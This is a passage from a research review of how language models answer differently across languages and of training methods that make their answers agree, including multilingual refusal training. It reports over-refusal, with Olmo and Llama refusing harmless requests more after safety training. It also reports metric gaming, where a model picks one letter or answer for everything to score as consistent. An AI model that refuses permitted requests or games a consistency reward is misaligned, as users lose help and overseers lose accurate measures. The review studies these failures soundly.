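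Neither the polyglot nor the multitude hypothesis fits well, because answers also change with details that should not matter, such as the order of the options. With the answers grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average uncertainty of 0.84 bits, and knowing the language reduced it by 0.19 bits. The method always gives the same response to the same prompt, so the remaining uncertainty, about three-quarters of the total, must come from those details.

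The effect of language varied greatly from statement to statement. For two of the models, the table shows how many of the eight languages had agree, neutral or disagree as the most common response.

| Statement, in brief | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| People need a job to develop their talents | 7 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 1 |
| Work comes before spare time | 2 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 5 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 1 / 1 / 6 | 1 / 0 / 7 |
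| Men should get jobs ahead of women | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 8 |
| Same-sex couples are equally good parents | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 |

The models agreed across languages, and with one another, on sex discrimination, same-sex parents and protecting the environment. Their answers differed most between languages on work and family duty. Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain the pattern, since developers teach models to avoid discriminatory statements but have less reason to teach them a view on leisure. They also suggest that training may have aligned the languages incompletely. The models are not recent, and the test covered only multiple-choice answers in European languages, so newer systems may behave differently in conversation.

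Someone who favours adaptation might welcome the differences over work and family because they think a model should reflect the values of each language's speakers. This argument holds only if the model's answers resemble those speakers' views. Labat and colleagues didn't compare the two, although they point out that their questions would allow it.

### Votes in four languages

Switzerland publishes official information about its national referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so models' answers can be compared across the four languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* gave models the official summaries of 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to answer yes or no. For six of the models, the table shows the share of votes on which the model gave the same answer in all four languages, followed by the share of yes answers in each language.

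| Model | Same answer in all four | German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral seems to answer no to most proposals in German and yes to most in Romansh. But it refused to answer 42 per cent of the Romansh questions, so its 82 per cent yes rate in Romansh is based on only about 28 answers. Counting refusals as no would lower the rate to about 48 per cent, still far above the German figure. The consistency score also leaves out refusals, so a vote counts as consistent if Mistral answered no in three languages and refused to answer in Romansh.

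Grok and Qwen both scored 83.3 per cent, but Grok voted no on nearly everything. If Grok's answers in the four languages were independent, with the same yes rate in each language as now, all four would still match about 61 per cent of the time. For Qwen, the figure would be about 12 per cent. Qwen's score is therefore much better evidence that its answers are linked across languages.

GPT-5.4's near-perfect score may have little to do with political judgement. In German, its answers matched the actual result on 97.9 per cent of the votes, so it may have remembered many of the results from its training text. For models with known release dates, the study found no significant drop in matches with the result on votes held after release. However, there were few such votes, so the study could have missed a real drop.

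The differences between the models' answers in different languages did not follow Swiss opinion. French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the models' French and German answers did not diverge most on the votes that divided those cantons most. With only 48 votes, the study could have missed a modest link. Still, Mistral's shift to yes in Romansh looks much more like a weakness in handling a small language than like adaptation to its speakers' views.

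Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found a closer match with public opinion on the war in Ukraine. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. Chupilkin scored each language from −100 to 100 by subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The scores favoured Ukraine in every language, ranging from −70.5 in Ukrainian to −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, with Russian at −45.0. Across 35 countries, the public tended to view Russia more favourably where scores in the country's official languages favoured Ukraine less, with a correlation of 0.57.

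Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text could explain the pattern, but did not trace any answer to particular text. Weak language skills could explain part of it. A model that is weak in a language may give middling ratings to statements favouring either side, which brings the balance closer to zero. That could make the answers in Sango look friendlier to Russia than they are. This explanation is less likely for Russian and Mandarin, which have plenty of training text.

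Even a perfect match with public opinion would not show that the model ought to vary its answers. Many Russian speakers live outside Russia, and many inside it disagree with their government. Someone who asks whether an invasion was justified is asking about the invasion, not about what most speakers of her language think.

### Territorial disputes

Adapting answers to the language of the question is harder to defend for territorial disputes. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, point out that people can accept that customs differ between cultures, but one country's claim to a territory excludes another's. They argue that a model should not give people different facts based on what it predicts they want to hear.

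The BorderLines benchmark has questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, written in English and the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all. GPT-4 named the country in control 76.9 per cent of the time in that country's language, but only 63.2 per cent of the time in the languages of rival claimants, a relative difference of about 22 per cent. The difference fell to about 10 per cent when GPT-4 was told to answer as a United Nations peacekeeper, and rose to 34 per cent when it was told to answer as a citizen of the country whose language was used.

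Telling GPT-4 to answer as a neutral peacekeeper did not always make its answers more consistent across languages. Asked about Crimea without a role, it answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, and as a peacekeeper it answered "Ukraine" in both. On the Golan Heights, which Israel controls but most countries recognise as Syrian, it answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic without a role. As a peacekeeper, it changed its Arabic answer to "Syria", so its answers in the two languages no longer matched.

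Models newer than GPT-4 show the same tendency. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 political issues, such as Kashmir, the Kuril Islands and Crimea. The models nearly always took a side. Switching the language was the most effective method the researchers tried for changing a model's position, and models tended to favour the country whose language was used. However, many of the prompts ended with the two countries in brackets as options, which discourages a neutral answer.

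### Reporting the disagreement

The answers about Crimea suggest a possible compromise. GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian but added that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, and it answered "Ukraine" in Ukrainian and added that the annexation was illegal. It could have said in both languages that Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014 and claims it as its own, but that most countries consider it part of Ukraine. Much of the apparent contradiction came from naming a single country when "belongs to" can refer to either control or legal title.

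A model that gives such a report in every language meets the cross-lingual requirement if it attributes the same claims to the same people each time. It also meets one demand of those who favour adaptation, because it doesn't present any country's view as neutral. Being even-handed here means giving every reader the same report, which can still give some claims more weight than others. A report that presented Russia's claim as equally well recognised would mislead readers in every language.

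Someone still has to decide which views to include and in what order. A report on osteoporosis that compares the American and German guidelines doesn't help a patient in Kenya, and it could be consistent across languages while leaving out most countries. A model can also wrongly report disagreement where the evidence is clear, for instance about how a drug works.

Giving a model sources from every side is not enough to produce a fair report. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), four older models answered the BorderLines questions after reading articles from state media, the news outlets that governments own or heavily influence. The models' answers agreed more across languages when the articles came from all the claimants than when they came only from the country whose language was used. But with articles from all the claimants, the English answers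 agreed least with Wikipedia, the study's measure of factual accuracy. The models had to name a single country, so they could not report the rival claims they had just read. The study did not test whether a model free to describe the dispute would do so equally well in each language.

The compromise works best for people who want to understand a dispute. A voter can read the arguments for and against a law and decide without the model recommending a side. A patient deciding on treatment needs more than a list of national guidelines. She also needs to know which one her doctor is likely to follow and how the evidence applies to her case, and the model needs her location to tell her.

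## Training and prompting models to agree across languages

Developers can use the cross-lingual requirement as a training target as well as a test. They give a model a question and its translation, compare the answers, and adjust the model to make them more similar. But the requirement doesn't determine which answer should change. If a model answers "Canberra" in English and "Sídney" in Spanish, changing either answer to match the other would satisfy it. Without an answer key, every training method has to treat the answers from some language, or some combination of languages, as correct.

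The training questions also have to be suitable, because a method that treats every difference between languages as an error will teach the model to abandon correct local answers, such as giving 911 as the emergency number in English and 112 in Spanish. Mistranslated question pairs also teach it to abandon correct answers.

### Four ways to choose the target

Suppose we ask a model in German, English, French and Spanish who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. It gives the right name, Tobias Meister, in German but the same wrong name in the other three languages. Four methods of making the answers agree would treat this case differently.

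INCLINE works while the model is answering and leaves its parameters unchanged. It first uses translated sentences to fit a matrix $W_l$ for each layer $l$, so that

$$W_l\, h_l(q_{\text{German}}) \approx h_l(q_{\text{English}})$$

where $h_l(q)$ is the list of numbers that the layer computes for a question. When someone asks a question in German, INCLINE uses these matrices to shift the numbers towards what the English version would have produced. It therefore relies on English, and in this example the shift could cost the model its correct German answer.

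English-preferred training changes the model's parameters, usually through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes two replies to the same prompt, labelled "chosen" and "rejected", and makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its starting point. If the English and German answers differ, the English answer, translated into German, becomes the chosen reply and the original German answer becomes the rejected one. In the example, the English answer is wrong, so the model learns to prefer the wrong name to Tobias Meister.

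CALM also uses preference pairs, but its chosen reply is the answer the model gives in most languages. This can correct a mistake the model makes only in English. Here, though, the German answer is outvoted three to one. Majority voting is especially risky for local facts, which a model may know in only one language.

Direct consistency optimization (DCO), which Liu and colleagues developed alongside their round-trip definition of consistency, compares the model's preferences among all candidate answers. If the model prefers one candidate to another in German, DCO trains it to have a similar preference in English, and vice versa. DCO treats no language as the standard, so a wrong answer can spread from any language to another.

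A simplified calculation shows how this could improve accuracy without an answer key. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.4 in Spanish, with "Sydney" as the only alternative. The odds in favour of Canberra are 9 to 1 in English and 2 to 3 in Spanish. If training brought both languages to the geometric mean of the odds, the result would be

$$\sqrt{9 \times \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 2.45, \qquad \text{a probability of } \frac{2.45}{3.45} \approx 0.71$$

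Canberra would then be the more likely answer in both languages, because the language that was right was also the more confident. If the model had been more confident in its wrong answer, both languages would have ended up favouring Sydney. (DCO need not settle exactly halfway.)

### Comparing the methods

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, tested all four methods on the same questions and models (Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse, with 4 to 8 billion parameters). Three of the five researchers had also worked on DCO, so the comparison is not fully independent.

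The three benchmarks were BMLAMA (facts, in 17 languages), MMMLU (exam questions, in 14) and XCSQA (common sense, in 16). BMLAMA's candidate answers are words such as "Madrid", while those in the other two are option letters. The researchers kept all the translations of a question together, so that no model was trained on one version and tested on another. They trained models on English paired with one other language, and separately on all the languages at once. The exceptions were INCLINE, which can only work with two languages, and CALM, which they ran only with all of them.

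The table gives results for Qwen 2.5. The first row shows the model's original RankC score (a measure of how similarly it ranks the candidates in two languages), followed by its accuracy. The other rows show the changes in percentage points.

| Method | BMLAMA | MMMLU | XCSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0 / 36.9 | 66.4 / 55.7 | 60.3 / 53.3 |
| INCLINE, two languages | −3.2 / −2.8 | −0.1 / 0.0 | −0.3 / −0.4 |
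| English-preferred, all languages | +21.0 / +18.1 | +1.2 / −0.3 | −1.4 / −13.4 |
| CALM, all languages | +2.3 / +2.1 | +2.4 / +1.2 | +0.6 / 0.0 |
| DCO, all languages | +15.6 / +15.0 | +8.9 / +2.5 | +10.1 / +5.2 |

DCO was the most reliable method. It raised RankC in all 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training set-up, by 6.2 to 20.4 points, and raised accuracy in 17 of them. It can still lower accuracy in a model's stronger languages. Qwen's English accuracy on XCSQA fell from 84.0 to 79.5 per cent, although this is a net loss of only nine correct answers on a 200-question test.

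English-preferred training gave Qwen its best results on BMLAMA but could do harm when the answers were letters. With two languages, it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11.3 points on MMMLU and 12.6 on XCSQA, and RankC also fell. Qi and colleagues suggest that English is a more useful guide when the answer itself has meaning. Training a model to prefer "Madrid" to "Vienna" teaches it something about a person's birthplace, whereas training it to prefer "C" to "B" may mostly teach it to favour a letter.

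CALM's gains were small because the majority answers used for training were often wrong. They were right only 38.6 to 59.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, while the models' English answers alone were right on 58 to 84 per cent of the test questions. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because CALM needs a pair of different answers to train on, so its training questions were probably harder. Still, when a model is weak in many of the languages, the majority answer is not very reliable.

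INCLINE's poor results contradict the gains reported in the original study. Qi and colleagues point out that the method is sensitive to its settings and to the sentences used to fit the matrices, so a different configuration might have done better.

On BMLAMA, DCO raised Qwen's accuracy by almost as much as its RankC, so much of the extra agreement may come from getting more answers right. On MMMLU, RankC rose by 8.9 points and accuracy by only 2.5, so higher accuracy probably explains less of the gain. The rest might come from more agreement across languages on the content of the answers, or only from a stronger shared preference for certain answer letters.

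Qi and colleagues checked whether the gains carried over to other tasks by training models on one benchmark and testing them on MMMLU. Training with DCO on BMLAMA raised RankC by 11 to 16 points on BMLAMA itself, but by less than one point on MMMLU for every model. Training on XCSQA, which has lettered answer options like MMMLU, raised RankC on MMMLU by 4.0 to 7.2 points. The models therefore seem to have learned to agree on a type of task more than to share knowledge between languages in general. A developer who wants consistent medical answers would probably have to train on medical questions, in the form people ask them.

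### Agreement without answers

The largest rise in consistency on MMMLU occurred because the model had begun to choose nearly the same letter for every question. When Qi and colleagues fitted INCLINE to Aya on BMLAMA and tested it on MMMLU, RankC rose from 71.7 to 98.2 per cent, while accuracy fell from 54.2 to 27.0 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

An invented test with four questions shows how this happens.

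| Correct option | English before | Spanish before | Both languages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | C |
| B | B | D | C |
| C | C | C | C |
| D | A | D | C |

Before the change, the model is right on three questions in each language, and its answers match on two. Afterwards, its answers match on all four questions, but it is right on only one. If the model also ranks the other letters in the same order every time, the top one, two, three and four candidates are the same in both languages, and RankC is 100 per cent.

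Measures that correct for accuracy don't solve this problem. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always chooses C with full confidence has an expected agreement of 25 per cent and an observed agreement of 100 per cent, so its $\kappa_p$ is a perfect 1. The test that separates gains in consistency from gains in accuracy would also give a misleading result, because the model now makes the same mistake in both languages whenever it is wrong.

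Reporting accuracy next to consistency exposes a model whose answers match across languages only because it always picks the same letter. Another check is to shuffle the options separately in each language and compare the content of the chosen options. With four options, a model that always picks C will then give matching answers only about a quarter of the time. In free-form answers, the equivalent failure is to give a stock reply such as "I'm not sure" to every question, which a tester can look for by counting how many different answers the model gives.

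### Whether local knowledge survives

Training for consistency might also remove differences that ought to exist. To check for this, Qi and colleagues took models they had trained on BMLAMA, MMMLU or XCSQA, whose questions should have the same answer everywhere, and tested them on GeoMLAMA and BLEnD, two benchmarks of knowledge that varies by place. They removed country names from the prompts.

Across three training benchmarks and three models, neither English-preferred training nor DCO systematically lowered accuracy on GeoMLAMA. English-preferred training changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.0 points. DCO had mixed effects, lowering Gemma's accuracy by 2.6 points after training on BMLAMA but producing gains elsewhere. INCLINE lowered accuracy in every case, by 11 to 15 points when fitted on BMLAMA. It also did badly on questions with universal answers, so it probably disrupted the models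 in general.

A stricter test used only the prompts whose correct answers differ between English and another language. For Qwen trained on BMLAMA, accuracy on the Chinese prompts started at 56.0 per cent, then rose by 0.5 points with DCO and fell by 1.5 points with English-preferred training. RankC rose by 4.8 and 3.6 points respectively. A higher RankC is not an improvement on these questions, but the rankings evidently became more alike with little loss of accuracy. The Persian results are less informative because accuracy started at only 15.8 per cent, which left little room for it to fall.

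Qi and colleagues suggest that the training had little effect because models already represent the two kinds of question differently. A simple classifier could separate them using either their words or the numbers inside the model. However, the model computes thousands of numbers for each prompt, and each pair of languages had only 125 prompts. A classifier can separate almost any two groups under those conditions, so the result means little unless it also holds for new prompts. Qi and colleagues warn that the separation may come from names, templates or translation style.

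BLEnD questions, such as those about common food in a school cafeteria, require free-form answers. Qi and colleagues tested only DCO on this benchmark. Replies in different languages became slightly more alike. Most changes in accuracy were below one point, but drops were more common outside English. The largest drop was 4.28 points, from about 49 per cent, for Gemma trained on XCSQA. Some drops may reflect changes in phrasing, since the marking requires an exact match.

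Both tests reward a model for inferring the user's location from the language, which is the wrong policy for a Spanish speaker in Chicago. They also don't measure the effect of locale-dependent questions in the training data. A developer who translates a large collection of everyday questions will almost certainly include some. Training would then directly discourage correct local answers and could do much more damage than it did in these experiments.

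### Working through other languages

Prompting can improve consistency without training. Diskind and colleagues asked models to translate a question into another language, answer it there, and translate the answer back. They wrote the instructions in the language of the original question. In the most successful single-attempt version, the model considered where the fact came from before choosing a language.

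One question, in Italian, was where Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had earned his law degree. Working through English, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires, a plausible guess for an Argentine lawyer. When it could choose the language, it reasoned from his name that Spanish sources were the most promising and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

The table compares several strategies on ECLeKTic, which tests facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one of its languages.

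| How the model answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly, in the language of the question | 38.4% |
| Reasoning in the language of the question | 44.6% |
| Working through English | 47.6% |
| Working through the language of the article, named in the prompt | 51.0% |
| Working through a language it chose from the fact's origin | 53.1% |
| Thirteen attempts in the language of the question | 50.6% |
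| Thirteen attempts in languages it chose | 59.3% |

Extra computation doesn't explain all of the improvement, because one attempt in a well-chosen language did better than thirteen in the language of the question. Telling the model the article's language was slightly less effective than letting the model work it out, perhaps because working it out helps the model recall relevant facts.

The model has to pick a final answer from its thirteen attempts, and it often picks badly. At least one attempt in the chosen languages was right for 81.7 per cent of the questions, but the model's final answer was right for only 59.3 per cent. Some of the right attempts will have been lucky guesses, so no selection method could recover them all. A majority vote, like CALM, is weak when only one or two languages lead to the fact. A selection step that could prefer a minority answer did slightly better than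 a plain vote on ECLeKTic, while the vote did marginally better on CLIKE, whose facts are more widely recorded.

Attempting each question in every test language raised consistency by 6.0 points more than higher accuracy could explain, compared with 1.7 points for reasoning in the language of the question. This may be partly because a Japanese question and its French translation lead to attempts in the same set of languages, so the model chooses among much the same answers each time.

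This approach doesn't change the model's parameters, and a developer can switch it off for questions about local customs or laws. But it takes more computation for every question, and its benefits last only while the special prompt is in use.

### Rewarding agreement

Reinforcement learning is another way to build agreement into the model itself. The model produces many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) rewarded agreement on arithmetic problems, whose numerical answers are easy to compare across languages.

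They started with 1,000 English problems, which the model translated for itself. It then answered each problem 32 times in every language. If $\hat q(y)$ is the share of answers equal to $y$ in some target group, the reward for answering $y$ is

$$R(y) = \log \hat q(y)$$

The target group can be the answers in the same language, the answers in English, or the answers in all the languages combined. Suppose the model answers 12 in 80 per cent of its English attempts and 15 in the rest, but splits its Swahili attempts equally between the two. With only these two languages, the rewards for a Swahili answer are:

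| Target group | Reward for 12 | Reward for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| English | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Both combined | −0.43 | −1.05 |

The Swahili target favours neither answer, the English target strongly favours 12, and the combined target favours 12 less strongly. If the correct answer is 15, training on either the English or the combined target will push the Swahili answers in the wrong direction.

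The combined target raised average accuracy on MGSM, a set of translated arithmetic problems, by 7.8 points for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 15.1 with 7 billion and 21.7 with 14 billion. In a comparison of targets on the 7-billion model, the English target raised accuracy by 16.8 points, the combined target by 15.4 and the same-language target by only 4.6. Relying on English makes sense when a model is much better at arithmetic in English than in its other languages, but Elhady and colleagues favour the combined target because it doesn't depend on one language being dominant.

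Some of these gains may not reflect better reasoning. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.2 per cent in Spanish and 37.4 in Russian, lower than the 1.5-billion model, which scored 48.8 and 46.5. The larger model is unlikely to have been worse at arithmetic in both languages. It may have written its answers in a form the scoring program could not read, or failed to use an ability it already had. A rival method that trained the 14-billion model on English reasoning alone gained 20.4 points, almost as much, but the model often reasoned in English and needed about three times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model produces).

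The benefits carried over better than in the comparison of DCO with competing methods. The 14-billion model gained 3.4 to 6.2 points on three other reasoning benchmarks, and a 7-billion model trained only in Bengali improved by 15.6 points in languages not used in that training. But the new tasks were still in mathematics and science. Learning to reason more consistently may help with many problems, but a model that learns to give the same birthplace for one person in every language is unlikely to become more consistent about another person's.

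The reward could also lead to the same failure as the fixed option letters. A model that answered 0 to every problem in every language would earn the maximum reward of $\log 1 = 0$, since every other value is negative. Elhady and colleagues' models became more accurate, so they did not collapse in this way. The training included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, and the run was short. A longer run would need regular checks against problems with known answers.

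### Teaching models to refuse in several languages

Refusal training has a clearer target, because the developer has decided which requests are harmful. A model can learn to refuse those requests in each language without comparing its replies across languages. Refusals are often less reliable in languages other than English, so training in English alone may not be enough.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal as the chosen reply and a harmful answer as the rejected one. They used DPO to train two Llama 3.1 models from which other people had deliberately removed the tendency to refuse. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged across the 12 languages.

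| Training data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Six high-resource languages, including English | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Every language except English | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| All 12 languages | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough, but only their results for the larger model support this. After English-only training, that model gave harmful answers to 19.8 per cent of the requests in Slovenian, compared with 1.5 per cent after training in all 12 languages. For the smaller model, English-only training worked slightly better on average than the full set. The English set was also only a twelfth of the size of the full one, so the larger model's better results after training in all 12 languages could come partly from seeing more examples.

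The smaller model gave few harmful answers after training, but it also replied less often in the language of the request. After English-only training, the share of replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40 per cent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. This may be partly because the refusals it was trained on were in English, but training without any English also led to some drops. Even before this training, the model replied in the right language to only 74 per cent of the Slovak requests. The larger model almost always used the language of the request, whatever its training.

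Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the safest of the existing models they tested, nearly always refused with the same English sentence. These refusals are consistent across languages, but a Latvian speaker who knows no English won't understand why she got no help.

Because every chosen reply in RefusEU is a refusal, training could also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Scores on general exam questions barely changed, which is some evidence against this, but exam questions rarely look like harmful requests. The main evaluation did not include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

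Neuwinger and colleagues tested for this directly. They trained models on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and general instructions, using prompts in 44 languages, and then applied DPO to pairs of the trained models' own replies. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got unsafe answers, then the percentage of matching harmless requests that the model refused.

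| Model | Before training | After the first stage | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 / 10.3 | 3.0 / 13.4 | 1.4 / 6.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 / 23.2 | 3.0 / 13.5 | 1.3 / 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 / 2.7 | 4.3 / 28.4 | 2.9 / 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 14.1 | 2.0 / 5.3 |

Both Apertus models improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Olmo's unsafe answers fell by 18.6 points, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 17.1 points, to seven times their previous level. Most of the change could therefore come from Olmo becoming more willing to refuse anything that sounded suspicious. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since the human reviewers had doubts about the "harmless" labels.

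Llama's refusals of the harmless twins almost returned to their original level after DPO, but its refusals on OR-Bench rose from 4.6 to 24.8 per cent. The score alone doesn't show whether this is severe over-refusal or whether Llama learned to refuse mainly the fifth or so of OR-Bench's prompts that may really be harmful. In the second case, a score of around 20 per cent would be correct and the original 4.6 per cent too low.

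The training helped languages that were absent from the data almost as much as those that were present, so a developer may not need examples in every language. It also weakened the models' arithmetic. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of English word problems, fell from 84.0 to 68.5 per cent. Neuwinger and colleagues think the quality of the general instructions in the mixture may have caused the drop.

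Miao and colleagues tried to limit such side effects by updating under 1 per cent of the model's parameters, chosen from the internal connections they had linked to refusals. They used the model's English behaviour as the guide. For Gemma 2 9B, unsafe answers on a test in five languages fell from 12.3 to 2.3 per cent, while ordinary DPO lowered them only to 11.5 per cent. English was a good guide for Gemma, which gave unsafe answers to 2.5 per cent of the English requests before training. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 14.6 per cent, so copying its English behaviour into other languages would also have copied many unsafe answers.
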